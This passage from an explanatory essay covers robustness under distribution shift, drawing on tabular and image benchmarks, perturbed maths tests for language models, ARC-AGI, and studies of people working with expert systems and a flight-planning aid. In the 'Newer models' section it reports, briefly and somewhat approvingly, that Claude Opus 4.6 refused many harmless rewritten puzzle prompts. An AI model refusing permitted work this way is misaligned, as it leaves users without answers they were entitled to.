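In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran a similar comparison on tabular records, the rows of figures and categories that banks, schools and hospitals keep. Well-tuned standard models lost 34 points when predicting whether a pupil at a new school would answer the next question correctly, the largest drop, and about 1 point when predicting income in a new region, the smallest. The median loss across the 15 tasks was about 5 points, and again the researchers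 had chosen only tasks with a measurable gap.

The larger losses tended to occur where the frequency of the outcome had changed most (correlation about 0.7). That change alone could explain some of the loss. A model that always predicts the same outcome scores 90% where 90% of cases have that outcome, but 60% where only 60% do. A model trained in the new setting might not do much better there, but TableShift's gap compares only the original model's scores in the old and new settings. Gardner and colleagues also found that robust training methods narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on familiar cases.

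### Accuracy on the line

The formula from the second ImageNet is one case of a more general pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data from its training distribution against its accuracy on data from outside it. They rescaled both axes to stretch the ends near 0% and 100%, so that a step from 98% to 99% takes up more space than one from 50% to 51%. On several kinds of shift, the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the rescaled scores on the new photographs. For 162 models trained on satellite images, it accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the rescaled scores outside the training distribution.

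The regularity held for methods as different as deep networks and nearest neighbours, which classifies a picture by the most similar ones in the training set. Collecting more training data of the same kind or training for longer moved a model along the same line. The error bound in the previous section would have allowed far more scatter. This regularity helps a developer choose among several models, because the one with the best ordinary test score will probably also do best after the shift. But that model may still lose a lot of accuracy, since the lines mostly lie below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal.

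Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. On the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Training on artificially altered copies of the slides reduced it considerably. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife.

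Models that score better inside the training distribution can do worse outside it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The shortcut example in the previous section follows this pattern. Teney and colleagues add that researchers who keep only the models with the best scores inside the distribution will miss such cases, because they discard the models that would reveal them.

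This criticism applies to TableShift, which selected its models by their accuracy on familiar data. TableShift also pools 15 tasks to get its correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Tasks that are easy on familiar data are often easy on unfamiliar data too, so the correlation may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. It is weaker evidence for a linear relationship than Miller and colleagues' plots, which show each shift separately.

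### Altering problems for language models

The classifiers above learned from one fairly narrow source. A large language model trains on so much text that it is hard to tell which questions fall outside its training distribution, and the public usually cannot inspect that text. Researchers therefore often take a familiar problem and change something that should not affect how it is solved.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For some models, such as GPT-4o, the overall drop was negligible.

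Irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and an open model from Meta both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%. First showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail generally did not restore its score. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this to mean that the models reproduced reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

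Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the basic comparison on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis gave each question its own level of difficulty, because fifty versions of one question are not independent pieces of evidence. They also found that the new versions contained systematically larger numbers, although the original paper had said the range did not increase significantly. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect disappeared under every alternative prompt wording they tried.

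This seriously weakens the general claim about reasoning. The other twelve models may still have been affected, since a test built on 100 questions can miss a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues argue that trouble with large numbers should not count as a reasoning error, which seems fair, but a model that fails on larger numbers is still brittle for someone who needs it to add them. Their analysis also doesn't cover the effect of irrelevant details, which had caused the largest drops.

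Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in graded steps, producing 4,473 tests. She counted a model as collapsed at the first step where its accuracy fell below 80% of its starting score. Google's gemini-2.5-flash handled added irrelevant sentences well, but OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini did not, so not all language models share the weakness in the kiwi example.

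All four of her models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. Their performance also collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. That result is harder to interpret because the test requires the model to ignore an added command to do something else, and a user who adds such a command in earnest would presumably want the model to follow it.

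Researchers can also control a model's training so that they know what lies outside it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes experiments on language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. The models learned to write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. The researchers then varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format, and found that the ability broke down outside the training distribution.

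The experiment is clean, but its models were trained only on an artificial task and lack the breadth of commercial models. Broad training may help by leaving fewer questions far from the training data, without changing how models perform on the questions that remain far from it. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, and so with commercial models doing well on nearly everything their users ask. *OMEGA* (2025) tries to separate kinds of novelty in mathematics. One kind of problem requires combining methods learned separately, such as finding common divisors and finding the roots of an equation. Another requires replacing a familiar method with a different way of thinking. Large collections of mathematics problems mix topics and difficulty levels, so one cannot tell from a poor score which of these abilities a model lacks.

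### Newer models

The models of 2026 withstand many alterations but not all, and a single model's results can differ sharply between tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that a person could undo with pen and paper. Some versions reversed the words, while others wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid or alternated the words of two problems. The prompt explained how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while models with openly available parameters lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Some of that loss may come from a length limit, because decoding the text takes up space and the benchmark marked answers wrong if they ran out of space.

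Claude Opus 4.6 did badly for another reason. It refused many of the rewritten prompts. A refusal earns no marks, but like MYCIN's "unrecognized response", it lets the person asking see that something has gone wrong.

Ordinary typing errors gave GPT-5.4 more trouble than zigzag writing did. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered the model's scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. This was the largest drop among the leading models tested, and scores fell most on school arithmetic. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but samples of 100 questions are weak support for such a strong claim. The result may differ from that of Golikov and colleagues because they told the model exactly how they had changed the text, whereas typing errors come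 without instructions, and reasoning cannot restore a number that an error has changed.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a short computer program will return for a given input. Across 684 programs, GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99% of the published inputs but only about 80% of altered ones. A small open model lost less than 2 percentage points, but it had started at 35%. GPT-5.2's score would fall this way if the published questions had leaked into its training data, but it could also have fallen because the altered inputs were harder.

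GPT-5.2 did better when the disturbance came in the middle of its reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into a model's written steps and asked it to continue. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a large Qwen model, but by much more for smaller models. In one example, GPT-4o-mini carried the mistake through to its final answer without flagging it.

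### ARC-AGI and novelty in puzzles

None of these papers tests GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Its results on ARC-AGI are among the strongest evidence against the view that learned systems cannot cope with anything new. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which memorised knowledge should help little. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 gives a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The best scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026, though the second figure comes from OpenAI's own table.

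ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive environments that the solver has to work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September.

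On the same day, the same model also scored 99.9%. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the environment and controls how much of its earlier steps the model can still use. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing this information. A company that builds the model into its own product will have yet another harness, and neither score measures how well the model will do there.

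The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 have new content, but developers know in advance that they will present coloured grids in pairs, and can train on any number of similar puzzles. Each puzzle also includes examples of its own rule, so a solver can check a guess against them before answering. By contrast, the braking model in the previous section had no icy stops to check its formula against.

High scores on ARC-AGI suggest that a model can adapt when given evidence of a change. If a shortage pushes up the price of used cars, a model given a few recent sales might work out the new relation between mileage and price. Without those sales, or some other sign of the shortage, it would have no new basis for revising its estimate.

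### Unforeseen shifts, leaked questions and absent users

These tests cover only the changes somebody thought to include. Koh and colleagues could test the tumour detector on a hospital missing from its training data because they had slides from one, and Golsefid's graded alterations belong to seven families she chose beforehand. Adding more tests helps, but nobody can calculate what fraction of future conditions the tests cover.

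Leaked test questions can make a model look more or less brittle than it is. GSM8K and the AIME problems are public, so their questions and answers may well be in language models' training text. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected this because 21 of their 25 models did unusually well on the original questions compared with the new versions. Suppose a model can solve 80% of such problems unaided and has memorised the answers to half of the rest. It scores 90% on the originals and 80% on new versions, and the drop looks like brittleness even though memorising answers has not made the model worse at solving new problems. But Mirzadeh and colleagues also published their templates and generated questions. If later models train on those, the drop could shrink without any gain in robustness. Keeping the questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, though developers can still train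 them on similar questions.

These tests also leave out the person who would use the answer. Someone reading o1-mini's working can see it take away five small kiwis and object, but someone given only the answer, 185, can't see that step. The tumour detector's fall from 93% to 70% at a new hospital is likewise a poor guide to how well a pathologist would do with it. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time alone. She would drop to 70% if she accepted every answer from the detector, and stay at 90% if she ignored them all. She could do better than 90% if she had some way of recognising the cases where she is wrong and the detector is right, and accepted its answers only in those.

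## Observation of people using early expert systems

In the 1980s, researchers who watched people use diagnostic programs at work saw failures that tests of the program by itself miss. Such tests supply the program with data and score its answer, but at work someone has to take the readings, enter them, judge whether the answer makes sense and act on it.

### Technicians and a diagnostic program

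Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe this kind of design. The technician enters data in response to a series of questions from the program, which eventually gives a diagnosis. Its designers assume that it can solve the problem by itself as long as the data are correct. A technician who wants to reason about the fault has to do so separately, because the program provides no way to enter a hunch.

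Woods, who had worked on the original study, later called this arrangement very brittle when complications arose. The case might be new to the program, special conditions might apply, the technician might make a slip in following an instruction, or the program might contain a bug. The design left the technician, whose official job was only to supply data, to notice that the session had gone wrong and find a way to recover.

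Suppose the program asks for the voltage at one terminal and the technician measures the terminal next to it. The program accepts the reading, rules out the true fault and goes on to ask sensible questions about the wrong part of the machine. A technician who has formed a view of the fault may find these questions odd and go back to check. One who only takes readings and follows instructions has no such view to compare the questions with.

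Taking an active part is not enough, though. Woods and colleagues describe similar studies of nuclear power plant operators, who worked from written instructions in simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the steps after circumstances had changed, a mistake that an active user avoids. Others made a mistake that an active user still risks. They saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect.

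In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when their instructions also explained the circuit's structure and function than when they only listed the steps. Lehner and Zirk reported in 1987 that people also worked better with an expert system when they had an accurate idea of how it reasoned.

Watching people at work can show how a failure unfolds, but not how often it happens. Woods and colleagues give no failure rate for the technicians, and any rate would depend on how many complicated faults the researchers set. Observation also doesn't separate the possible causes of a failure. A technician who fails may know too little about the equipment, may have misread a question, or may have stopped thinking about the fault because the program was leading the diagnosis. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one and hold the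 others fixed.

When a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator, radiation in a part of the plant that should have none points to the fault almost at once. If a power failure has disabled the radiation monitors, the remaining early signs fit several explanations, and the crew has to notice that the water level in one steam generator is abnormally high. Woods and colleagues report that experienced crews took much longer to diagnose the fault without the radiation signal. Because the fault was the same in both cases, the missing signal can reasonably explain the delay.

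### Person and machine as one system

In the mid-1980s, Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that designers should plan and evaluate the person and the program together, as a single "joint cognitive system". Developers at the time mostly asked whether the program's solutions were usually correct. If users ignored the solutions, developers treated this as a separate problem of acceptance. Woods cited a proposal to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them.

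Under such a design, the user has to gather data for the program and filter out its bad solutions. Woods noted that very little was known about how well people do this filtering. Their performance depends on how well they can tell good solutions from bad ones, and on how much evidence they want before rejecting a solution.

A small calculation shows how demanding the job is. Say a program is right in 90% of cases. Its user wrongly rejects 5% of the correct solutions and gets those cases wrong. To match the program's own score, she must catch and repair 45% of its wrong solutions, because

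0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10 × 0.45

If conditions change and the program is right only half the time, she breaks even by catching 5% of its errors. Accepting every answer is therefore a fairly good policy in familiar conditions, but a user who learns it there will get half the cases wrong after the change.

Blame complicates the user's choice to accept or reject the program's advice. The user is responsible for the outcome, but the program controls how the problem gets solved, which Woods calls a responsibility-authority double bind. Woods and colleagues point out that in hindsight a user is wrong if they rejected good advice, followed bad advice, or rightly distrusted the advice but then failed to solve the problem. Woods feared that people would respond by always rejecting the program's solutions or never daring to reject them.

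After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, managers at one American nuclear plant required staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, yet staff were personally liable to fines for errors. Larry Hirschhorn's 1993 study, which Woods and colleagues summarise, found that staff had developed a covert system of work that reading the procedures alone would not have revealed. One worker described it as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

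To understand what good advice looks like, Woods turned to studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved the immediate problem but not the underlying one. In the better sessions, the adviser and the person seeking help shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods saw a striking parallel between the poor sessions and the standard expert system. But the people seeking help in the better sessions were experienced computer users, so their knowledge may explain some of the success.

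### The hardest cases and the lost practice

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related difficulty in industrial control in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts her starting observation that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases. The operator also has to check that the automation is working correctly. An unskilled person wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

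Operators used to learn manual control by doing the routine work that automation now does. Woods extended the worry about losing skill to reasoning. He asked how, if recognising a wrong diagnosis takes some expertise, people would acquire or keep that expertise once a program made the diagnoses. He had no measurements of lost skill in users of expert systems. He did report that some developers he had met were reluctant to let their programs teach users by explaining diagnoses, in case the users learned enough to leave and compete with the company.

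Woods quotes an example from integrated circuit design that combines both problems. A program lays out the whole circuit without involving the engineer and leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to connect them, but doesn't know why the program put the components where it did and has to rethink the layout from the beginning. The engineer can see that the five wires are unconnected, but not the errors in a layout that only looks complete.

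### A hardware store as a model of cooperation

Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues at the University of Colorado tried to build aids that share the work differently. In *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, Fischer and Reeves (1992) reject several assumptions behind the question-and-answer design, among them that users can state their problem fully in advance and that they will ask for help when they need it. People can't ask about something they don't know exists. Fischer and Reeves also hold that nobody can fully spell out a system's background assumptions. If so, designers can't prevent every misunderstanding, and an aid needs ways to detect and repair those that occur.

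To see how people manage this, they recorded conversations between customers and sales staff at McGuckin Hardware in Boulder, Colorado, a store with more than 350,000 different items. One customer wanted a small fastener to attach a sign to a square metal pole. The salesperson showed him one that needed too large a hole. The customer pointed to another, but it was for hollow doors. The salesperson doubted that a third would hold in a strong wind. They settled on a self-tapping bolt, which cuts its own thread. The customer had not known such bolts existed.

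Another customer asked for two heaters for a downstairs hallway. The customer and the salesperson had already agreed on the heaters when the customer mentioned that a staircase at one end made the hallway cold. The salesperson then suggested putting a door across the stairs or a ceiling fan above them to blow the warm air back down. An expert system for choosing heaters could have recommended the right ones and ended the session there.

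Fischer and Reeves found that misunderstandings were common in these conversations, but that the two people nearly always cleared them up. Either person could ask, explain or change the subject. The staff also admitted when they were unsure. When a customer proposed a hardened bolt for extra strength, the salesperson warned that it might shear and said he didn't know whether it would be any better.

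Fischer and Reeves chose the store because it had an excellent reputation and was growing and profitable. They had no recordings from a less successful store, so they could not tell whether staff at the two kinds of store talked to customers differently. Mistakes were also unusually easy to catch in this setting, because the customer and salesperson could pick up a bolt and see whether it suited the job, whereas a doctor may wait days to learn that a treatment was wrong.

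The group's own programs were more modest. One monitored a user's work in a text editor and offered unrequested advice, and another commented on code the user had written, an early form of critiquing. Fischer and Reeves judged that all of them fell short of real cooperation and noted that they dealt with fairly simple tasks. Letting the user take more of the initiative also meant that someone had to supply the program with more elaborate knowledge. Designers who can't foresee every problem may also fail to foresee everything a user will volunteer.

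### Whether human experts are fragile too

All these proposals rely on a person to cope when the program fails. One objection is that human experts also do badly when their task changes. Fischer and Reeves cite a study of Brazilian children working as street vendors, who got 98% of their calculations right on the street but only 37% on mathematically identical problems outside the market.

In *PERFORMANCE =/= BEHAVIOR*, Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989) examined the same weakness in professionals. They asked six students and three factory schedulers with six to twenty years' experience to repair production schedules after a disruption, such as a machine shutdown. The task was a simplified version of one from the schedulers' own factory, with magnetic cards on a metal board representing jobs on three machines. Everyone talked through their reasoning on video.

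On an easy first problem, the experts took about one minute on average and the students nearly four. Their speed did not differ significantly on the three other problems analysed, nor did the quality of their schedules on any of the four. With only three experts and six students, the study could detect only large differences, and on the hardest of the four problems two of the three experts produced a workable schedule, compared with two of the six students. Still, the experts' years of experience gave them less advantage than one would expect.

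The recordings show some causes of the trouble. The most experienced scheduler kept wanting to change the length of a production run, as he would at the factory, but the cards had a fixed length. He took two cards to be different products, and realised only after about eleven minutes that they were parts of one job. He also found it hard to ignore factory rules that the researchers had dropped.

Huguenard and colleagues concluded that some pieces of the scheduler's knowledge no longer fit the task, while the rest remained sound. All three experts began the hardest problem with the same efficient series of moves, but the students had no such shared approach. This makes expert fragility look milder than the fragility MYCIN showed with cholera. The scheduler could also say that he didn't see how to do what he wanted under the new rules. But the researchers had explained those rules to him beforehand,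 whereas nobody briefs a doctor whose patients have gradually changed.

The objection therefore weakens the case for relying on a person to catch the program's errors, but does not defeat it. Their joint performance depends on whether the person and the program fail on the same cases. If a program's designers left out a disease, a doctor who has never seen it may be no help, but one who has treated it often may spot the mistake at once.

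The aid's design can also make its user more fragile. Huguenard and colleagues warned that designers who simplify a display may remove features that experts rely on. The experts then have to keep track of the missing features in their heads while solving the problem.

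## The flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

In the early 1990s, a group at Ohio State University and elsewhere built three versions of a planning aid and gave each version to different airline pilots. They wanted to isolate the effect of the program's design, which observation alone could not do. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) reported the results in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. The researchers knew of a weakness in their program and chose one test case so that the program would give bad advice.

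The task was to reroute an aircraft in flight. Crews do this often, because a storm, a closed runway or a medical emergency can disrupt the plan made before take-off. Routes mostly follow fixed airways, called jet routes, between named navigation points. Air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, also help choose the new route, which has to balance safety, fuel, arrival time and comfort.

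The program used two screens. One showed the aircraft's route on a map of the United States, and the pilot could overlay the current weather or a one-hour forecast. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared up to four routes by time, distance and remaining fuel. In the first version, the pilot sketched a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence, and the program calculated the altitudes, times and fuel. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The third version had both tools and also displayed an alternative route as soon as it detected a problem with the original. This automatic suggestion was based on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence, no precipitation and the same destination.

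Thirty male pilots from eight airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report on the project, describes how the pilots thought aloud while a video camera recorded them and the computer logged their actions. In a debriefing, each pilot judged the full range of possible routes, including those he had not explored.

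The program's weakness was that it treated forecasts as certain. If the forecast map showed a gap between two storms, the program classified the gap as safe to fly through. Airline pilots know that storms can grow or drift off their predicted path. The researchers wanted to find out whether pilots who saw the program's suggestion first would still use that knowledge.

### Two cases in which the suggestion was sound

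In the first case, the aircraft had just left Portland for the Chicago area, and a line of thunderstorms 37,000 feet high lay across its route. The aircraft could not climb above 33,000 feet. All 30 pilots chose to fly around the storms to the north. Nine of the ten in each computer-assisted group took the program's northern route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketchers took it, and six stayed further north. Layton and colleagues report a p-value below 0.004 for the difference, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the version of the program had no effect.

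The researchers trace the difference to the decision, partway round the storms, whether to continue east or start turning south towards Chicago. Sketchers had to choose the next navigation point, so they zoomed in on that part of the map and saw that the southward leg ran close to the storm's forecast position. This led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One sketcher said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

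Of the 20 pilots with computer help, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine, often without displaying the jet routes. One asked the program for a route, saw that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. He did not mention that the forecast might be wrong.

Both the closer route and the more cautious ones were reasonable, so nobody made a bad decision, but the case shows that the version of the program affected what the pilots thought about. The researchers arrived at the explanation in terms of single legs only after seeing the results. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but hadn't realised that this applied to Case 1. They remark that they had made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group.

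The comparison also varied two things at once. The sketchers had no suggested route, and they had to build their own from separate legs. Either difference could have made them more cautious. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed another group of pilots who received a suggestion and had to inspect it leg by leg.

In the second case, the aircraft was flying from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, and again met a solid line of storms. The southern end looked easier to get round, but the southern route had headwinds while the northern route had tailwinds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer help went north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. This difference was also statistically significant, though less strongly (p < 0.044).

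Seven sketchers opened the wind display and three never did. Only three of the ten pilots who could ask for a route opened it, but those ten did better than the sketchers because the program proposed the northern route. The aid clearly helped here, but these pilots could just as easily have accepted a route with bad winds.

### A gap between two storms

The third case began two minutes after take-off from Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a flight to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged across the route.

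A pilot who asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation got the same eastern route. If he allowed light turbulence and precipitation, the program gave a western route, which the researchers considered clearly better. Asking for the smoothest flight therefore led to the more dangerous route, because the program planned as if the gap would stay where it was forecast.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten sketchers. Nobody flew the route, so there is no outcome to prove that it was poor. But Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots in the automatic group concluded in the debriefing that their own choice was very poor, so they evidently had the knowledge to reject it. The debriefing may have made the route easier to reject by asking them to consider every route, which they had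 not done when they chose.

Not all of the other nine sketchers found good routes. One went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, during which a real aircraft would have kept moving.

The last case involved a single storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north saved about 3 minutes and 2% of the fuel. But the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots usually prefer to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Five sketchers, five pilots in the on-request group and seven in the automatic group went north. Most of the others went south, and one in each group kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The automatic group's slight preference for the suggested northern route could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues think the effect may have been weaker because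 the pilots had far fewer plausible routes to choose from.

This case had no agreed right answer. One pilot quoted by Smith and McCoy explained, "It's 3 minutes longer to the south, but that stuff's moving to the north." Another might reasonably prefer to save the time and fuel. The rate at which pilots accept a suggestion is therefore a poor measure of whether it has misled them, because some would have chosen the same route anyway.

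### The argument against "overreliance"

Four pilots in the automatic group accepted advice that was wrong, which is overreliance if the word describes an outcome. Layton and colleagues object to it as an explanation. If the pilots had accepted the route because they trusted the program blindly, they would have had no reason to work out another. This table shows how many pilots in each group of ten explored more than one class of route in detail, for example one to the north of a storm and one to the south:

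| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Route on request | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Automatic suggestion | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The automatic group explored the least in the first two cases but the most in Case 3, where the suggestion was poor (p < 0.022 for the difference between groups). These pilots started with one finished route on the screen. If the researchers counted that route, a pilot needed to produce only one of his own to appear in the total. Even so, nine of the ten produced an alternative.

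The recordings show how a pilot could compare two routes and still choose the worse one. Before looking at the weather maps, one pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested eastern route with the original route on time, fuel and turbulence. He then sketched a western route, found that it passed through moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and chose the eastern route instead. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer to go west.

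Several others in his group made the same mistake. They rejected the western route on a single criterion, saw no plausible alternative, and went back to the suggestion by default. Like the pilots in Case 1, they gave no sign of considering that the forecast for the eastern route might be wrong. But the turbulence reached only some altitudes, and a pilot in the on-request group had dealt with a similar problem on his own western route by raising the altitude of one leg.

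People often simplify a decision by rejecting an option for one fault, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972 as elimination by aspects. The sketcher who chose the eastern route did much the same without any suggestion. At each navigation point he took the leg that seemed to keep him further from the storms. His first choice led him east, and he never compared a whole eastern route with a whole western one. He also planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map, when he should have used the current weather. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, on the way to the western route, but the current map showed none.

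This sketcher never saw the suggestion, so he could not have relied on it too much. His mistake also complicates the explanation of Case 1. Choosing one leg at a time made some pilots more careful about the forecast in that case, but it prevented him from seeing the larger choice in Case 3. Layton and colleagues conclude that the effect of a design depends on the details of the situation. A designer can learn very little about what to change from a label such as "overreliance".

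Their evidence rules out blind acceptance but not a milder kind of trust. The pilots who went back to the eastern route had held the western one to a stricter standard. Someone who trusts a program may do this, looking for faults in his own plan while assuming that the program has already checked its own. One of the 30 pilots later praised the program, saying that using it was "like delegating responsibility". The researchers did not report a separate measure of trust, so it is hard to know whether these pilots were lenient towards the eastern route because it came from the computer or because they saw it first.

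The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If pilots trust the program too much, it may help to warn them that it treats forecasts as certain. If they give too much weight to the first route they see, it may help to show the best route on each side of the storm together. Layton and colleagues proposed the second approach but did not test it. They warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one was poor.

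They also proposed an alert that would warn a pilot when a route might pass too close to a developing storm. This could have helped in Case 3, where the researchers already knew what was wrong with the program. If the designers have not noticed a weakness, though, nobody would know what the alert should look for.

Checking that users had looked at the evidence would not have revealed the problem either. In every case, at least nine of the ten pilots in each group opened the radar display. Those who accepted the eastern route had generally seen the storms on either side of it but had not thought about what the storms might do next.

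### How strong the evidence is

Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the choices in Case 3, where four of ten pilots in the automatic group and one of ten sketchers chose the eastern route. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30 for this difference. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, which could justify a one-sided test, but that still gives 0.15. For the two-sided value to fall below 0.05, at least seven pilots in the automatic group would have had to choose the eastern route.

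The observed difference is 30 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points fewer poor choices with the automatic suggestion to about 60 points more. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or a very large harmful one. The experiment would have needed more than 30 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%.

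In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a technical report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state the result more forcefully, saying that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct for these 20 pilots, but it depends on a difference of three people. If one more sketcher had gone east, the ratio would have fallen to two.

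An earlier count also conflicts with the published one. In December 1991, when the researchers had tested 27 pilots, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten in the automatic group, one of seven sketchers and none of nine in the on-request group made the bad choice. The on-request group had only one pilot left to test, so its count could not have risen from none to the published three. The researchers may have reclassified some routes, or the earlier figures may include only pilots who later judged their own choice to be poor.

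The discrepancy affects what one can conclude about timing. Automatic suggestions look much more harmful than requested ones in the 1991 figures, but there is hardly any difference in the 1994 figures, four against three. Pilots in the on-request group could also ask for a route very early. One did so in Case 3 after only a brief look at the weather, so his experience was close to that of a pilot in the automatic group. He then sketched a western route and chose it.

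The cases came in a fixed order, so pilots in the automatic group had seen two good suggestions in a row before they reached the poor one in Case 3. This may have made them more willing to accept it. The order is realistic, because many systems perform well for a long time before they fail, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a poor suggestion from the effect of having seen good ones first.

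The evidence that the design changed how pilots worked is stronger than the evidence that it led them to a poor decision. The large difference in Case 1 and the recordings of what pilots said and did support the first claim. The second claim depends mainly on Case 3, where the think-aloud recordings and the debriefing make the researchers' account plausible, but the counts are too small to establish it.

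Smith and McCoy used the project to question the rule that designers should keep a person "in the loop". They pointed out that the rule would be silly if the computer were perfect, and that pilots and dispatchers also make mistakes. They argued that designers should instead estimate how often each type of situation will arise and how well the person and the computer will handle it together.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 rerouting problems resemble Case 2, the other 10 resemble Case 3, and the proportions from the pilots' experiment hold exactly. With sketching alone, pilots would send 396 flights on the slower southern route and one between the severe storms. With automatic suggestions, they would send none on the slower route and four between the storms. The suggestions would save about 53 hours of flying time but lead to three more dangerous choices. An airline might well decide that the time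 saved did not justify the added danger, but it could not weigh the two without estimating how often cases like Case 3 occur.

### The repetition with dispatchers

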